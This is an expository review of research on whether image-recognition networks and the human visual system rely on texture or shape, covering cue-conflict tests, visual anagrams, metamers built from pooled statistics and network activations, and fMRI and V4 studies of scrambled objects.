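*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network might follow texture when the two cues conflict and still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. The paper also criticises the images. Style transfer covers the background with texture as well as the object, which gives texture more space, and a texture made of many clocks or chairs also contains small shapes and colours. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

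In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the background texture from cue-conflict images, and shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, this raised the score about as much as training on stylized images did, even though the networks had not changed.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To disrupt texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage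 of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture filter | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Swin (a vision transformer) | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP (a vision transformer trained with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

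Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The large effect of training on ResNet-50 agrees with the results of Hermann and colleagues.

The comparison between the two cues is uneven because the manipulations differ in strength. On the researchers' scales, a similar texture filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle because it removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

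The choice of categories also matters. Telling a dog from a car requires little surface detail, but ImageNet includes many dog breeds. When Burgert and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of only 62% of its accuracy after texture filtering, compared with 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than filtering did for 88% of the classes.

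The scoring rule widened the gap between the network and people. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. When they instead took the most probable category as the answer, the basic ResNet-50's score on the 6-by-6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%.

### Whether shuffling also damages texture

Burgert and colleagues give shuffled images a texture score of 1.000, meaning no loss. The score averages two measurements, the variance of brightness within small windows and the share of the image's power at high spatial frequencies. Both depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, so spectrally matched noise would also score about 1, though it lacks the texture's higher-order statistics. The researchers also capped the score at 1, so it cannot register any extra fine detail from the new edges between squares.

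The size of the squares suggests that the damage is considerable. In a 6-by-6 grid, each square is about 37 pixels wide. A patch 33 pixels wide fits inside it at only 5 of 37 positions in each direction, so about 2% of such patches lie within a single square. In a 3-by-3 grid, where the squares are about 75 pixels wide, the figure is about 33%.

The 33-pixel BagNet ignores how its patches are arranged, but the 6-by-6 shuffle would still damage nearly all of them. A network that relied on texture elements of that size could therefore show the same pattern as the basic ResNet-50, with a modest loss from the 3-by-3 shuffle and a severe one from the 6-by-6 shuffle. If the patches were only 9 pixels wide, 61% would stay intact even under the 6-by-6 shuffle. Running BagNets on the shuffled photographs would show how much of the loss comes from damaged patches.

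Some of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, even if its elements have shapes of their own. A row of bottles is a texture by this definition, but Burgert and colleagues would count each bottle's contour as local shape. Both groups' results are compatible with a ResNet-50 that relies much more on structures tens of pixels wide than on the overall outline.

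### Ambiguous textures and the problem with ratios

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked whether people can recognise both the shape and the texture in the original cue-conflict images. Twenty-two people named both for each image they saw. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

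The replacement images came from 20 classes, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The shape images show white contours on a black background. The texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. Another 66 people judged the replacement images.

| Images | Cue | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue-conflict images | Shape | 0.73 | 78% |
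| Original cue-conflict images | Texture | 0.29 | 42% |
| New images | Shape | 0.98 | 99% |
| New images | Texture | 0.80 | 87% |

People have trouble naming the textures in the original images, but the textures themselves may be only part of the reason. Each original image contains a competing shape, which people find hard to ignore, while each new image presents one cue alone. The new classes were also chosen to be distinctive. A fairer comparison would use the original 48 texture photographs by themselves.

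A second criticism is that the formula for shape bias ignores how often a network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but shape bias on the original images increased.

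How strongly convolutional networks favor texture also depends on which answers are allowed. When the networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape for an average of 4% of the original images and the texture for 21%. When they could choose only from the test categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give shape biases of about 16% and 40%.

Kim and colleagues therefore score shape and texture separately, using the rank of the correct class among all 1,000. The correct class earns 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth, and the score is the average over all images. A ResNet-50 was almost balanced, with texture making up 0.49 of the sum of its two scores, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

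The separate scores are an improvement, but the new balance is hard to interpret because it compares how well a network recognises hourglasses from their contours with how well it recognises strawberries from their surface. A different choice of classes could shift the balance toward either shape or texture. No image in the new set contains a conflict, so the test measures how well a network can use each cue, not which cue decides its answer when both are present.

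### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues designed a test using visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Local texture cannot help, so an observer has to use the way the pieces fit together to recognise both.

The pairs come from a diffusion model, a program that turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step. Each time, the program works out what to remove to make the picture more like a wolf. It then rearranges the pieces of the picture and works out what to remove to make the new arrangement more like an elephant. It puts the pieces of this second correction back in their original order, combines it with the first, and applies the result.

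The test has 72 image pairs from nine animal categories. A network's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it classifies both animals correctly, so random guessing would score about 1.2% (1/81).

| Network | Training | Pairs correct, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Images with text | 56 | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP (G/14) | Images with text | 56 | 78% |
| DINOv2 (B/14) | Images without labels | 44 | 61% |
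| ViT-B/16 | Images with class labels | 17 | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | Images with class labels | 12 | 17% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Images with class labels | 4 | 6% |

The best networks came close to human performance. Across all 86 networks, the anagram score correlated only moderately with shape bias (r = 0.64). Training on stylized images raised shape bias sharply but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can evidently learn to ignore texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

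The two pictures in a pair are not perfectly matched. New features can form where pieces meet, and a network might recognise the animal from these alone. This is unlikely, because BagNets can use such features but not the whole arrangement, and they scored near chance. The researchers also cropped each picture from 256 to 224 pixels a side before testing, which removed 23% of its area. The crop cut off different parts of the pieces in each arrangement, so the networks did not receive exactly the same pieces in both pictures.

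The pictures imitate paintings, and some of the gap between ResNet-50 and SigLIP could arise because a network trained only on photographs may do badly on paintings in general. However, Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal responses. In the final layers of EVA-CLIP, the responses to two wolves made from different pieces were more alike than the responses to a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. In ResNet-50, the responses to pictures with the same pieces remained more alike at every layer.

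### Transformers and vision-language models

The best networks on the anagrams are all transformers, but being a transformer is not enough to do well. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT in the table are both ViT-B/16 models with similar ImageNet accuracy (75% and 76%), yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. Hermann and colleagues had similarly found that replacing convolution in ResNet-50 with attention between nearby positions barely changed shape bias (20.2%, against 23.2% with convolution).

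A transformer's training seems to determine whether it uses distant parts of the image. Doshi and colleagues restricted each patch's attention in DINOv2 to its close neighbours. Doing this in the middle layers greatly reduced the anagram score, whereas blocking only attention to the neighbours had little effect. The ordinary ViT depended less on distant patches.

In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP came closest to people, keeping 76% of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and three of DINOv2. All six were significantly biased toward shape on the new images, but only four were on the original cue-conflict images.

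These studies do not show which part of the training is responsible. OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion captioned images and DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions, while ImageNet has fewer than 1.5 million images. The amount and variety of data could matter as much as the captions or the training goal.

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one convolutional network on the same data, varying only the balance between two tasks, naming the object and modelling which images are probable. Shape bias rose with the weight on modelling images and reached about 0.7 in the best mixed versions. They suggest that local texture can be enough to name an object, while a probable image also has to make sense as a whole.

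Blur is a simpler alternative to that explanation. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Max Wolff and colleagues, which found that blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduces part of the advantage of generative models. Blur removes fine texture, so it can raise the ratio without improving the network's use of shape. Testing the mixed versions on visual anagrams would help distinguish the two explanations.

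The vision-language models in these comparisons are image encoders trained to match pictures with text. A chat assistant that answers questions about pictures passes such an encoder's output to a language model, and its answers could follow shape more or less than the encoder's own classifications do. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues used decoders to recover shape from networks whose classifications followed texture.

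## Images that a person or a model cannot tell apart, from 2011

Decoders can recover information that a visual system keeps but does not use. Researchers find out what information the system has lost by making metamers, which are physically different images that produce the same response in the system. The idea comes from the study of colour.

### Colour matching

In a colour-matching experiment, a person adjusts a mixture of coloured lights until it looks the same as a test light. *Probing sensory representations with metameric stimuli* (Simoncelli, 2015) gives this as the classic example of metamers. Isaac Newton had already noted that a mixture of wavelengths can have the same colour as a single wavelength (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026, *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*). Such matches led to the hypothesis that the eye reduces every light to three numbers. Physiologists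 took more than a century to discover that this is because the retina has three types of cone.

Suppose light has power at only four wavelengths, and each of the three types of cone adds up the power at two neighbouring wavelengths. A light with powers 2, 2, 2 and 2 produces cone responses of 4, 4 and 4. So does a light with powers 3, 1, 3 and 1. No later stage of vision can distinguish these lights, because it receives the same cone responses from both.

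The same reasoning applies to later stages of visual processing. If two images produce identical responses throughout one stage, and all later stages depend on it, the images must look the same even if earlier stages distinguished them. An experimenter with a correct model of what a stage computes should therefore be able to change an image a great deal without anyone noticing.

### Windows that grow away from the point of gaze

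People see less detail further from the point they are looking at. Freeman and Simoncelli (2011), in *Metamers of the ventral stream*, modelled this loss as averaging. Their model computes Portilla–Simoncelli statistics in many overlapping pooling windows, which get larger away from the point of gaze. Their size is set by the scaling, which is a window's width divided by its distance from the point of gaze. With a scaling of 0.5, a window 10 degrees away is 5 degrees wide. The synthesis starts from noise and matches the original image's statistics in every window, which leaves the centre nearly intact and jumbles the edges.

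Averaging over larger windows discards more information. If a row of four pixels has brightness 1, 3, 5 and 7, changing it to 3, 1, 7 and 5 preserves the average of each pair, while reversing it to 7, 5, 3 and 1 preserves only the average of all four. A system that averages over pairs would detect the second change but not the first. An experimenter can therefore enlarge the windows until observers start to notice a difference between the images. The largest scaling at which they don't notice one, called the critical scaling, estimates the size of the visual system's own windows.

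Freeman and Simoncelli found a critical scaling of about 0.5. Receptive fields in V1, V2 and V4 also widen with distance from the point of gaze, at a different rate in each area, and published measurements for V2 came closest to 0.5. *Supplementary Information for Metamers of the Ventral Stream* describes a control model built on V1 responses, which had a critical scaling about half as large.

The result also fitted Bouma's law, the rule that an object is hard to identify when others are within about half its distance from the point of gaze. This effect is called crowding. Later writers took the agreement to mean that averaging in V2 explains both crowding and what scenes look like away from the point of gaze. That argument works only if the model pools the right statistics, because with the wrong ones the critical scaling need not correspond to any brain area.

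### Comparing a match with the original

Freeman and Simoncelli's observers compared synthetic images only with one another and never saw the original photographs. *Metamers of the ventral stream revisited* argued that a strong test must include the original. For example, two patches of white noise with the same brightness and contrast as a photograph are hard to tell apart, but both are easy to tell from the photograph.

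Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) ran that test in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, using Freeman and Simoncelli's code. Eight observers saw three images in a row and picked the odd one out. Ten of the photographs were "scene-like", with faces, buildings, text or long edges, and ten were "texture-like", with large areas of grass, gravel or fur. The table gives the critical scaling and its 95% credible interval.

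| Comparison | Scene-like photographs | Texture-like photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic images | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.50) |
| Original and synthetic image | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) | 0.36 (0.29 to 0.43) |

At a scaling of 0.5, every observer could tell the synthetic images from the originals. The lowest critical scaling matters most, because if the visual system used fixed windows, synthetic images made with windows of that size would have to be indistinguishable from the originals for every photograph. For two scenes the estimate was about 0.14, and even that may be too high, since observers easily spotted the synthetic versions of both at 0.25, the smallest scaling the researchers could produce (each image took about 35 hours). Wallis and colleagues conclude that the windows would have to be at least as small as V1 receptive fields, which removes the link to V2.

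The researchers chose the photographs partly by how hard similar images had been in a pilot experiment, which weakens the comparison between scenes and textures. They also had more trouble matching the statistics of the scenes, but the difference between scenes and textures remained after they left out the four worst matches. In a second experiment, they chose photographs without regard to difficulty and replaced one circular patch, centred about 6 degrees from the point of gaze, with a synthetic texture. Observers were close to chance in texture-like regions, even when the patch had a radius of nearly 5 degrees, but in scene-like regions they readily detected the three largest of the four patch sizes.

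If people saw only texture statistics away from the point of gaze, it should not matter what the patch replaced. The first model might still have failed because it used the wrong statistics, so Wallis and colleagues built a second model that pools VGG-19 features. Observers could also tell its images from the originals, again more easily for scenes. The researchers suspect that both models lack a way to divide a scene into objects and surfaces before averaging. In support, they found that photographs with more junctions between edges had lower critical scalings, but they formed that hypothesis after seeing the results and had only 20 photographs.

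### Why the comparison matters

Broderick and colleagues, including Simoncelli, responded with models that use simpler statistics. Their luminance model computes only the average brightness in each window. Their energy model adds the average squared output of filters at four orientations and six scales, for 25 statistics per window. Observers saw a very large image, 54 by 42 degrees, for a fifth of a second. It then reappeared with one half changed, and they had to say which half.

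| Model | Comparison | Synthesis started from | Critical scaling | Statistics, as a share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | Original and synthetic | White noise | 0.017 | 19.6% |
| Luminance | Two synthetic | White noise | Too hard to measure | |
| Energy | Original and synthetic | White noise | 0.065 | 34.7% |
| Energy | Original and synthetic | Another photograph | 0.068 | 31.5% |
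| Energy | Two synthetic | Another photograph | 0.114 | 11.6% |
| Energy | Two synthetic | White noise | 0.252 | 2.6% |

The critical scaling for the energy model varied almost fourfold depending on the comparison and starting image. Based on the last row, people would seem to register about one statistic for every 40 pixels, compared with about one for every three pixels based on the third row.

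Broderick and colleagues attribute this to the image from which the search for a match starts. The luminance model does not constrain fine detail, so a synthetic image keeps the fine detail of its starting noise, and patches of fine noise look much alike. An observer can therefore fail to tell two such images apart even when both look different from the photograph. Starting from another photograph leaves traces that people notice, such as the lines between tiles or a row of power cables. Experimenters should therefore look for the smallest critical scaling across different starting images. The evidence from photographic starts comes from one observer, who was also an author, but the effect on comparisons between two synthetic images was large.

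This supports Wallis and colleagues on the choice of comparison, but the two groups disagree about the effect of image content. In the new data, critical scaling hardly varied between photographs, but how easily observers spotted larger distortions did. Observers did little better than chance on a picture of a llama, much of it cloud-like, however large the windows were, but they did very well on a view of New York full of straight edges. Broderick and colleagues argue that metamers predict only when two images become indistinguishable, just as colour matching cannot be used to predict how different two shades of blue look. This does not account for the earlier finding that critical scaling itself differed between scenes and textures. The new study did not test texture statistics, so the difference may be specific to them.

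The critical scaling was lowest for brightness, higher for energy, and highest for the texture statistics that Wallis and colleagues tested. This order fits a visual system that averages more complex features over larger areas. But the exact value of the critical scaling does not reliably indicate which brain area is involved. V1 neurons resemble the filters of the energy model, yet the model's critical scaling of 0.065 is far below the scaling of their receptive fields.

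*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (January 2026) uses a generative model, MetamerGen, instead of fixed statistics. MetamerGen builds a new scene from features of the places where a viewer looked directly and coarser features of the rest. In one experiment, ten people saw two scenes, one after the other, and judged whether they were the same. They answered "same" for 54.5% of the generated scenes when MetamerGen used both kinds of features, and for 45.8% when it used only the coarser ones. It did worst with only the features from direct gaze, which leave out the scene's layout.

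These percentages are not comparable with a critical scaling, because someone who answers "same" may have noticed a difference and thought it too small to count, or may have forgotten details of the first scene. The test measures something closer to what people remember and understand of a scene than to what their eyes discard.

### Matching every activation in a layer

Nobody can yet read out all the responses in a person's V2, so researchers running the experiments above have to guess which statistics matter. In an artificial network, they can read every activation and create an image that matches them all. Jenelle Feather and three colleagues introduced such images, called model metamers, in a 2019 conference paper. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger study in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

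The program runs a photograph through a network and stores the activations A of one layer. It then changes a white-noise image, whose activations are A′, to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over every feature map and every position. This is a much stricter demand than matching a Gram matrix. In the earlier example with two maps, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), reversing the positions in both left the Gram matrix unchanged. The same reversal gives a mismatch of √4/√7, or about 0.76, by this formula.

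Two images that match perfectly at a layer can differ only in information the network has discarded by that layer. For example, rectification turns both −2 and −5 into 0, and pooling that keeps the largest value in a block turns both (3, 1) and (0, 3) into 3. These losses add up from layer to layer, so late layers should have many more metamers than early ones.

Activations stuck at zero hinder the search, as they do in texture synthesis, so Feather and colleagues calculated the corrections as if the matched layer had no rectification. Each image took 24,000 steps.

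### Checking the match, and asking people

A search like this gets close to an exact match but never reaches one, so Feather and colleagues set two conditions. First, the activations had to agree far better than those of unrelated images. The researchers measured agreement in three ways, two of them correlations, and each measure had to fall outside the range found for a million random pairs of training images. Second, the network had to put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. The researchers trained a classifier for any network that lacked one.

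If two images match at one layer, they also match at all later layers, provided that no signal bypasses that layer. Some networks, including ResNets, have connections that skip layers, so in those the researchers matched images only at stages where all the paths come together.

The experiments used metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Most experiments had 20 to 23 participants, and nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph.

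Feather and colleagues tested whether people could name the object in a network's metamers. People should be able to do this if the network discards only what they also disregard when they name an object. Participants did not have to judge whether a metamer looked identical to the photograph, as they would in a colour-matching experiment. That would be unfair to a network trained only to name objects, since a person could notice a change in shading that has nothing to do with the object's identity.

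### Recognition from layer to layer

Metamers for early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. People's recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last layer. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no detectable pattern. The networks recognised the metamers as accurately as the photographs. People's recognition declined in this way for all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, including five trained on larger datasets than ImageNet. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and so did two networks that recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sound like noise.

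Training on stylized images reduces a network's texture bias, but it made the metamers no easier for people to recognise, so texture bias does not explain the failure. A network can learn to follow shape when shape and texture conflict and still give the same response to an object and to an image that people see as noise.

A network's Brain-Score was also a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 networks, recognisability correlated at most modestly with the scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. Metamers are very different from the fixed set of images that Brain-Score uses.

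### Adversarial training and aliasing

Adversarial training made the largest difference. At each step, the training program finds a small change to a photograph that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, then trains the network to give the right one. Researchers call the resulting networks robust. People recognised the metamers of all five robust networks in the main experiments better than those of standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size didn't help. Late-layer metamers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

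Resistance to misleading changes probably does not by itself make a network's metamers more recognisable. Across 25 robust networks, resistance did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099).

Another pair of networks separates the two properties more clearly. Many networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only every second position, which can cause aliasing, where a fine pattern turns into a false coarse one. For example, keeping every second value of the stripes 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 1, 1, the same as a uniform patch of 1s. The network then cannot tell the stripes from the patch, although a person could. Averaging neighbouring values first would give 0 for the stripes and 1 for the patch.

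Feather and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet that blurs its maps before shrinking them, and another whose first stage imitates V1 and adds noise during training. The two were equally resistant to misleading changes, but the network with blurring had much more recognisable metamers. Its metamers improved mainly in the middle layers and changed little in the final layers, so aliasing accounts for only part of the problem.

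### Whether other networks recognise the metamers

To test whether networks trained on the same photographs all discard the same information, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the others. The other networks mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did much better with metamers from robust networks. Across 219 layers from many networks, people recognised the same metamers that other networks did.

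Standard networks therefore seem insensitive to differences that affect both people and other networks. Adversarial training removes some of these individual blind spots. People may have individual blind spots too, but nobody can check by making a metamer of one person's visual system. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable, because changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks.

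A network that fails the test discards differences that people notice and use to name objects, so its late layers can't fully account for human recognition. The brain could still contain a similar representation, along with others that preserve the lost information. Passing the test proves little by itself, because a network that copied its input would also pass. Its only metamers would be the original photographs.

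### Whether the search finds unusual images

The images that match a photograph at a late layer include the photograph itself and probably many other recognisable pictures. A search that starts from noise could keep finding unrecognisable matches, much as searches from noise in experiments by Broderick and colleagues produced synthetic images that looked alike.

Part of the conclusion holds despite this objection, because a single unrecognisable image with matching activations proves that the network ignores a difference that people notice, however unusual the image is. Feather and colleagues also tried other search procedures, which changed how the metamers looked but left recognition poor. Closer matches were no more recognisable than looser ones. When they made the search favour smooth images, people recognised AlexNet's metamers better, but still not as well as those of a robust AlexNet.

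The comparison between networks is more open to doubt, because robust networks may have fewer unrecognisable matches, or the search may be less likely to find them. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect the second explanation, but they cannot rule it out.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze, which starts with a reference image and a single unit, usually one that stands for an object class such as "cup". It looks for images that preserve the unit's response but differ as much as possible from the reference at some earlier stage. The search needs no gradients. In each round, a generator trained on natural images turns 50 lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. The program ranks the pictures on both goals, without combining them into one score, and bases the next round on the best 30%.

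The look of the pictures depended on the stage at which they had to differ. Differences in the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Differences in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and differences in a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people then named the objects, choosing from 12 categories. The late-layer images were the most recognisable for a standard ResNet-50, whereas recognition fell with depth for a robust one. The robust network's images were more recognisable overall, but its advantage shrank in the late layer. The paper's 2026 revision also compares the images directly with metamers made by Feather's method. The table gives the percentage of images that standard networks of other kinds classified correctly (chance is 8.3%).

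| Images made from ResNet-50 | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers, standard training | 99.9 | 93.9 | 31.0 |
| Metamers, adversarial training | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, standard training | 39.7 | 47.6 | 77.9 |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, adversarial training | 84.3 | 72.2 | 72.1 |

The opposite trends for the standard network are compatible because "late layer" means something different for each type of image. A late-layer metamer has the same late-layer activations as its photograph, while a late-layer Stretch-and-Squeeze image has late-layer activations that are as different as possible. Still, the results show that the standard network also gives strong "cup" responses to unusual but recognisable cups, so the noise-like metamers are only some of the images it accepts.

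Two features of the method limit how well it can test the objection. First, it tries to preserve only one unit's response, which is a far weaker condition than preserving a whole layer, and the program did not always succeed. In one test on the robust network, the response fell by an average of 34%. Second, the generator favours natural-looking pictures, and those it made for the standard network lacked the fine, high-frequency patterns that such networks often respond to. Some of the gain in recognisability may therefore come from the generator.

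The standard network's metamers in the table were barely matched to their photographs. In the network's late layer, they were on average 357 units from their photographs, almost as far apart as two photographs of the same class (385). In the robust network the distance was 8, compared with 239 for two photographs. The poor match could be one reason other networks failed to recognise the standard network's metamers. Images like these would probably not have passed the checks that Feather and colleagues used, so this concern applies less to the 2023 results.

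A fairer test of the objection would match whole layers in both kinds of network, start each search from photographs of other objects as well as from noise, and keep only the images that pass the same check. If the robust network's metamers were still easier to recognise whichever image the search started from, the search would be unlikely to explain the difference.

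## Testing whether the arrangement of features is encoded, from 2022

Given a photograph of a face, a texture synthesis program produces an image with eyes and mouths in the wrong places. A visual system would respond differently to the two images if it encoded where the features sit relative to each other, but in the same way if it encoded only which features are present. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, used scrambled objects to test which is true of the human visual cortex.

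### How complex the features are and how far they move

The experimenter controls how far features can move by choosing the size of the region over which the program matches statistics. If the region is the whole image, a feature can appear anywhere. If the program divides the image into a grid and matches each square separately, a feature must stay in its square.

Suppose a row of four positions contains, in order, an eye, an eye, a nose and a mouth. With one region, the features can appear in 12 different orders. With two regions of two positions each, only the nose and mouth can trade places, which leaves 2 orders. With four regions, only the original order is possible.

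The experimenter also controls how complex the matched features are by choosing which network layer supplies them. If the program matched only edges from an early layer, a system could tell the face from the scramble just because the scramble had no eyes. Matching deeper features rules out that explanation and leaves arrangement as the main difference between the images.

Texture matching never completely separates features from their arrangement. A deep unit may respond to an eye beside a nose, and matching that unit's statistics then tends to keep the two together. An experimenter can therefore test sensitivity to arrangement only above a certain scale.

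Gatys and colleagues varied the depth of the features, and Freeman and Simoncelli varied the size of the pooling windows. Jagadeesh and Gardner's synthesis method controls the two independently.

### Finding the real object

Jagadeesh and Gardner found that people could easily pick out a photograph of an object from synthetic images that contained similar complex features in scrambled positions. They also built observer models, which convert a system's responses to the images into a choice. Some used fMRI responses from category-selective regions of the human visual cortex, which respond more to one kind of picture, such as faces, than to others. The rest used responses from a model of macaque inferotemporal cortex or from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. None of the models could identify the real object.

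This doesn't have to mean that the photograph and the scrambles produced the same response. A simple observer model picks the image whose response is furthest from the others. Suppose three voxels, the small blocks of tissue that fMRI measures, give these responses:

| Image | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scramble A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Scramble B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

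Every pair of responses is √8, or about 2.8, apart. The three images are easy to tell apart, but none stands out from the other two, so the model's choice of the odd one out is at chance.

Noisy measurements could also make an observer model fail. To check for this, Jagadeesh and Gardner tested their models on image categorization tasks. All the models could predict human performance on these tasks, so the recordings contained useful signals. However, a dog and a car differ in texture as well as shape, so a system with no information about arrangement might still categorize them. Success at categorization therefore does not guarantee that the signals were fine enough for the harder task.

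The networks' failure is less surprising than the cortex's, because the synthesis had matched the images on features from a network of the same kind. The failure also may not extend to networks trained differently, since the networks that did best on Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams had learned from captioned images.

### A texture-like code or the wrong readout

Jagadeesh and Gardner next tried a readout specific to each image. This made the representation more sensitive to the natural arrangement of features, so category-selective cortex does contain some of the information needed to find the real object. In the example above, a readout of voxel 1 alone gives 2 for the photograph and 0 for both scrambles, so the photograph now stands out.

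They conclude that these regions do not represent objects explicitly. They think the cortex instead provides complex, texture-like features that later processing can combine in different ways, which would help people learn new kinds of object. Jagadeesh adds in the dissertation *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022) that attention is needed to turn these features into a form that supports object perception.

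A sceptic could answer that the first observer models used the wrong readout. The brain need not compare images by their overall distance in voxel responses, since a neuron in a later area could give some inputs much more weight than others. If a suitable readout succeeds, the cortex encodes arrangement in the decoding sense, and the first result reflects only a poor choice of decoder.

The disagreement depends on how general the successful readout is. In the example, a readout that uses only voxel 2 makes scramble A stand out, so a readout whose weights can be chosen freely enough can single out any image. Success would be more impressive if weights chosen with some scrambles still singled out the photograph among new ones. Even then, a person who sees an unfamiliar object doesn't know in advance which weights to use. If one set of weights separated photographs from scrambles even for objects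 that weren't used to fit it, that would favour the sceptic. If every object needed its own weights, the cortex would be closer to the set of reusable features that Jagadeesh and Gardner describe.

### Photographs and scrambles in V4

Recordings from single neurons avoid the coarse averaging of fMRI. Lieber, Oleskiw and colleagues (2024), in *Responses of neurons in macaque V4 to object and texture images*, recorded from V4 in two awake macaques. They varied only the size of the image regions in which they matched the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics. This produced series of images that changed gradually from a photograph of a natural or man-made scene to a full scramble.

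*Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images* (Lieber et al., 2025) reports that V4 neurons responded equally strongly to photographs and to their scrambled counterparts, but that populations of neurons were 50% better at discriminating pairs of photographs than pairs of scrambles. An experimenter who compared only average firing would have wrongly concluded that V4 ignores arrangement.

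Both results are possible because photographs produced a wider range of responses. A neuron might fire 2, 10 and 18 spikes for three photographs and 8, 10 and 12 for their scrambles. The average is 10 in both cases, but the responses to the photographs are much easier to tell apart when firing varies from one presentation to the next.

Lieber and colleagues take this as evidence that V4 relies significantly on shape, but texture alone could also explain it. A photograph may have gravel on the left and empty sky on the right, whereas a full scramble spreads the gravel over the whole picture. A V4 neuron responds to only part of the image, so across many photographs its receptive field will sometimes contain only gravel and sometimes only sky, while across scrambles it will usually contain a mixture. A neuron that measured only the texture in its receptive field could therefore respond over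 a wider range to photographs than to scrambles. Comparing photographs and scrambles with equally varied statistics inside the receptive field would separate the two explanations. Visual anagrams would also help, since both pictures in a pair show an object.

### Sensitivity to light scrambling

Classifiers using V4 responses could distinguish photographs from scrambles, but they were worse at distinguishing lightly scrambled images from fully scrambled ones. Responses to partly scrambled images were closer to those for full scrambles than to those for photographs, even when the change was hard to see. V4 responses therefore don't change in proportion to the amount of scrambling, because a small disturbance of the photograph's structure produces most of the change.

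Lieber and colleagues looked for the same pattern in measures of image similarity, which engineers use to judge how badly compression or blur has damaged a picture. Standard measures did not show the pattern, so simple differences between the images probably don't cause it. The pattern did appear in DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity), which compares images using a trained network's feature maps and which its developers fitted to human judgements of image damage.

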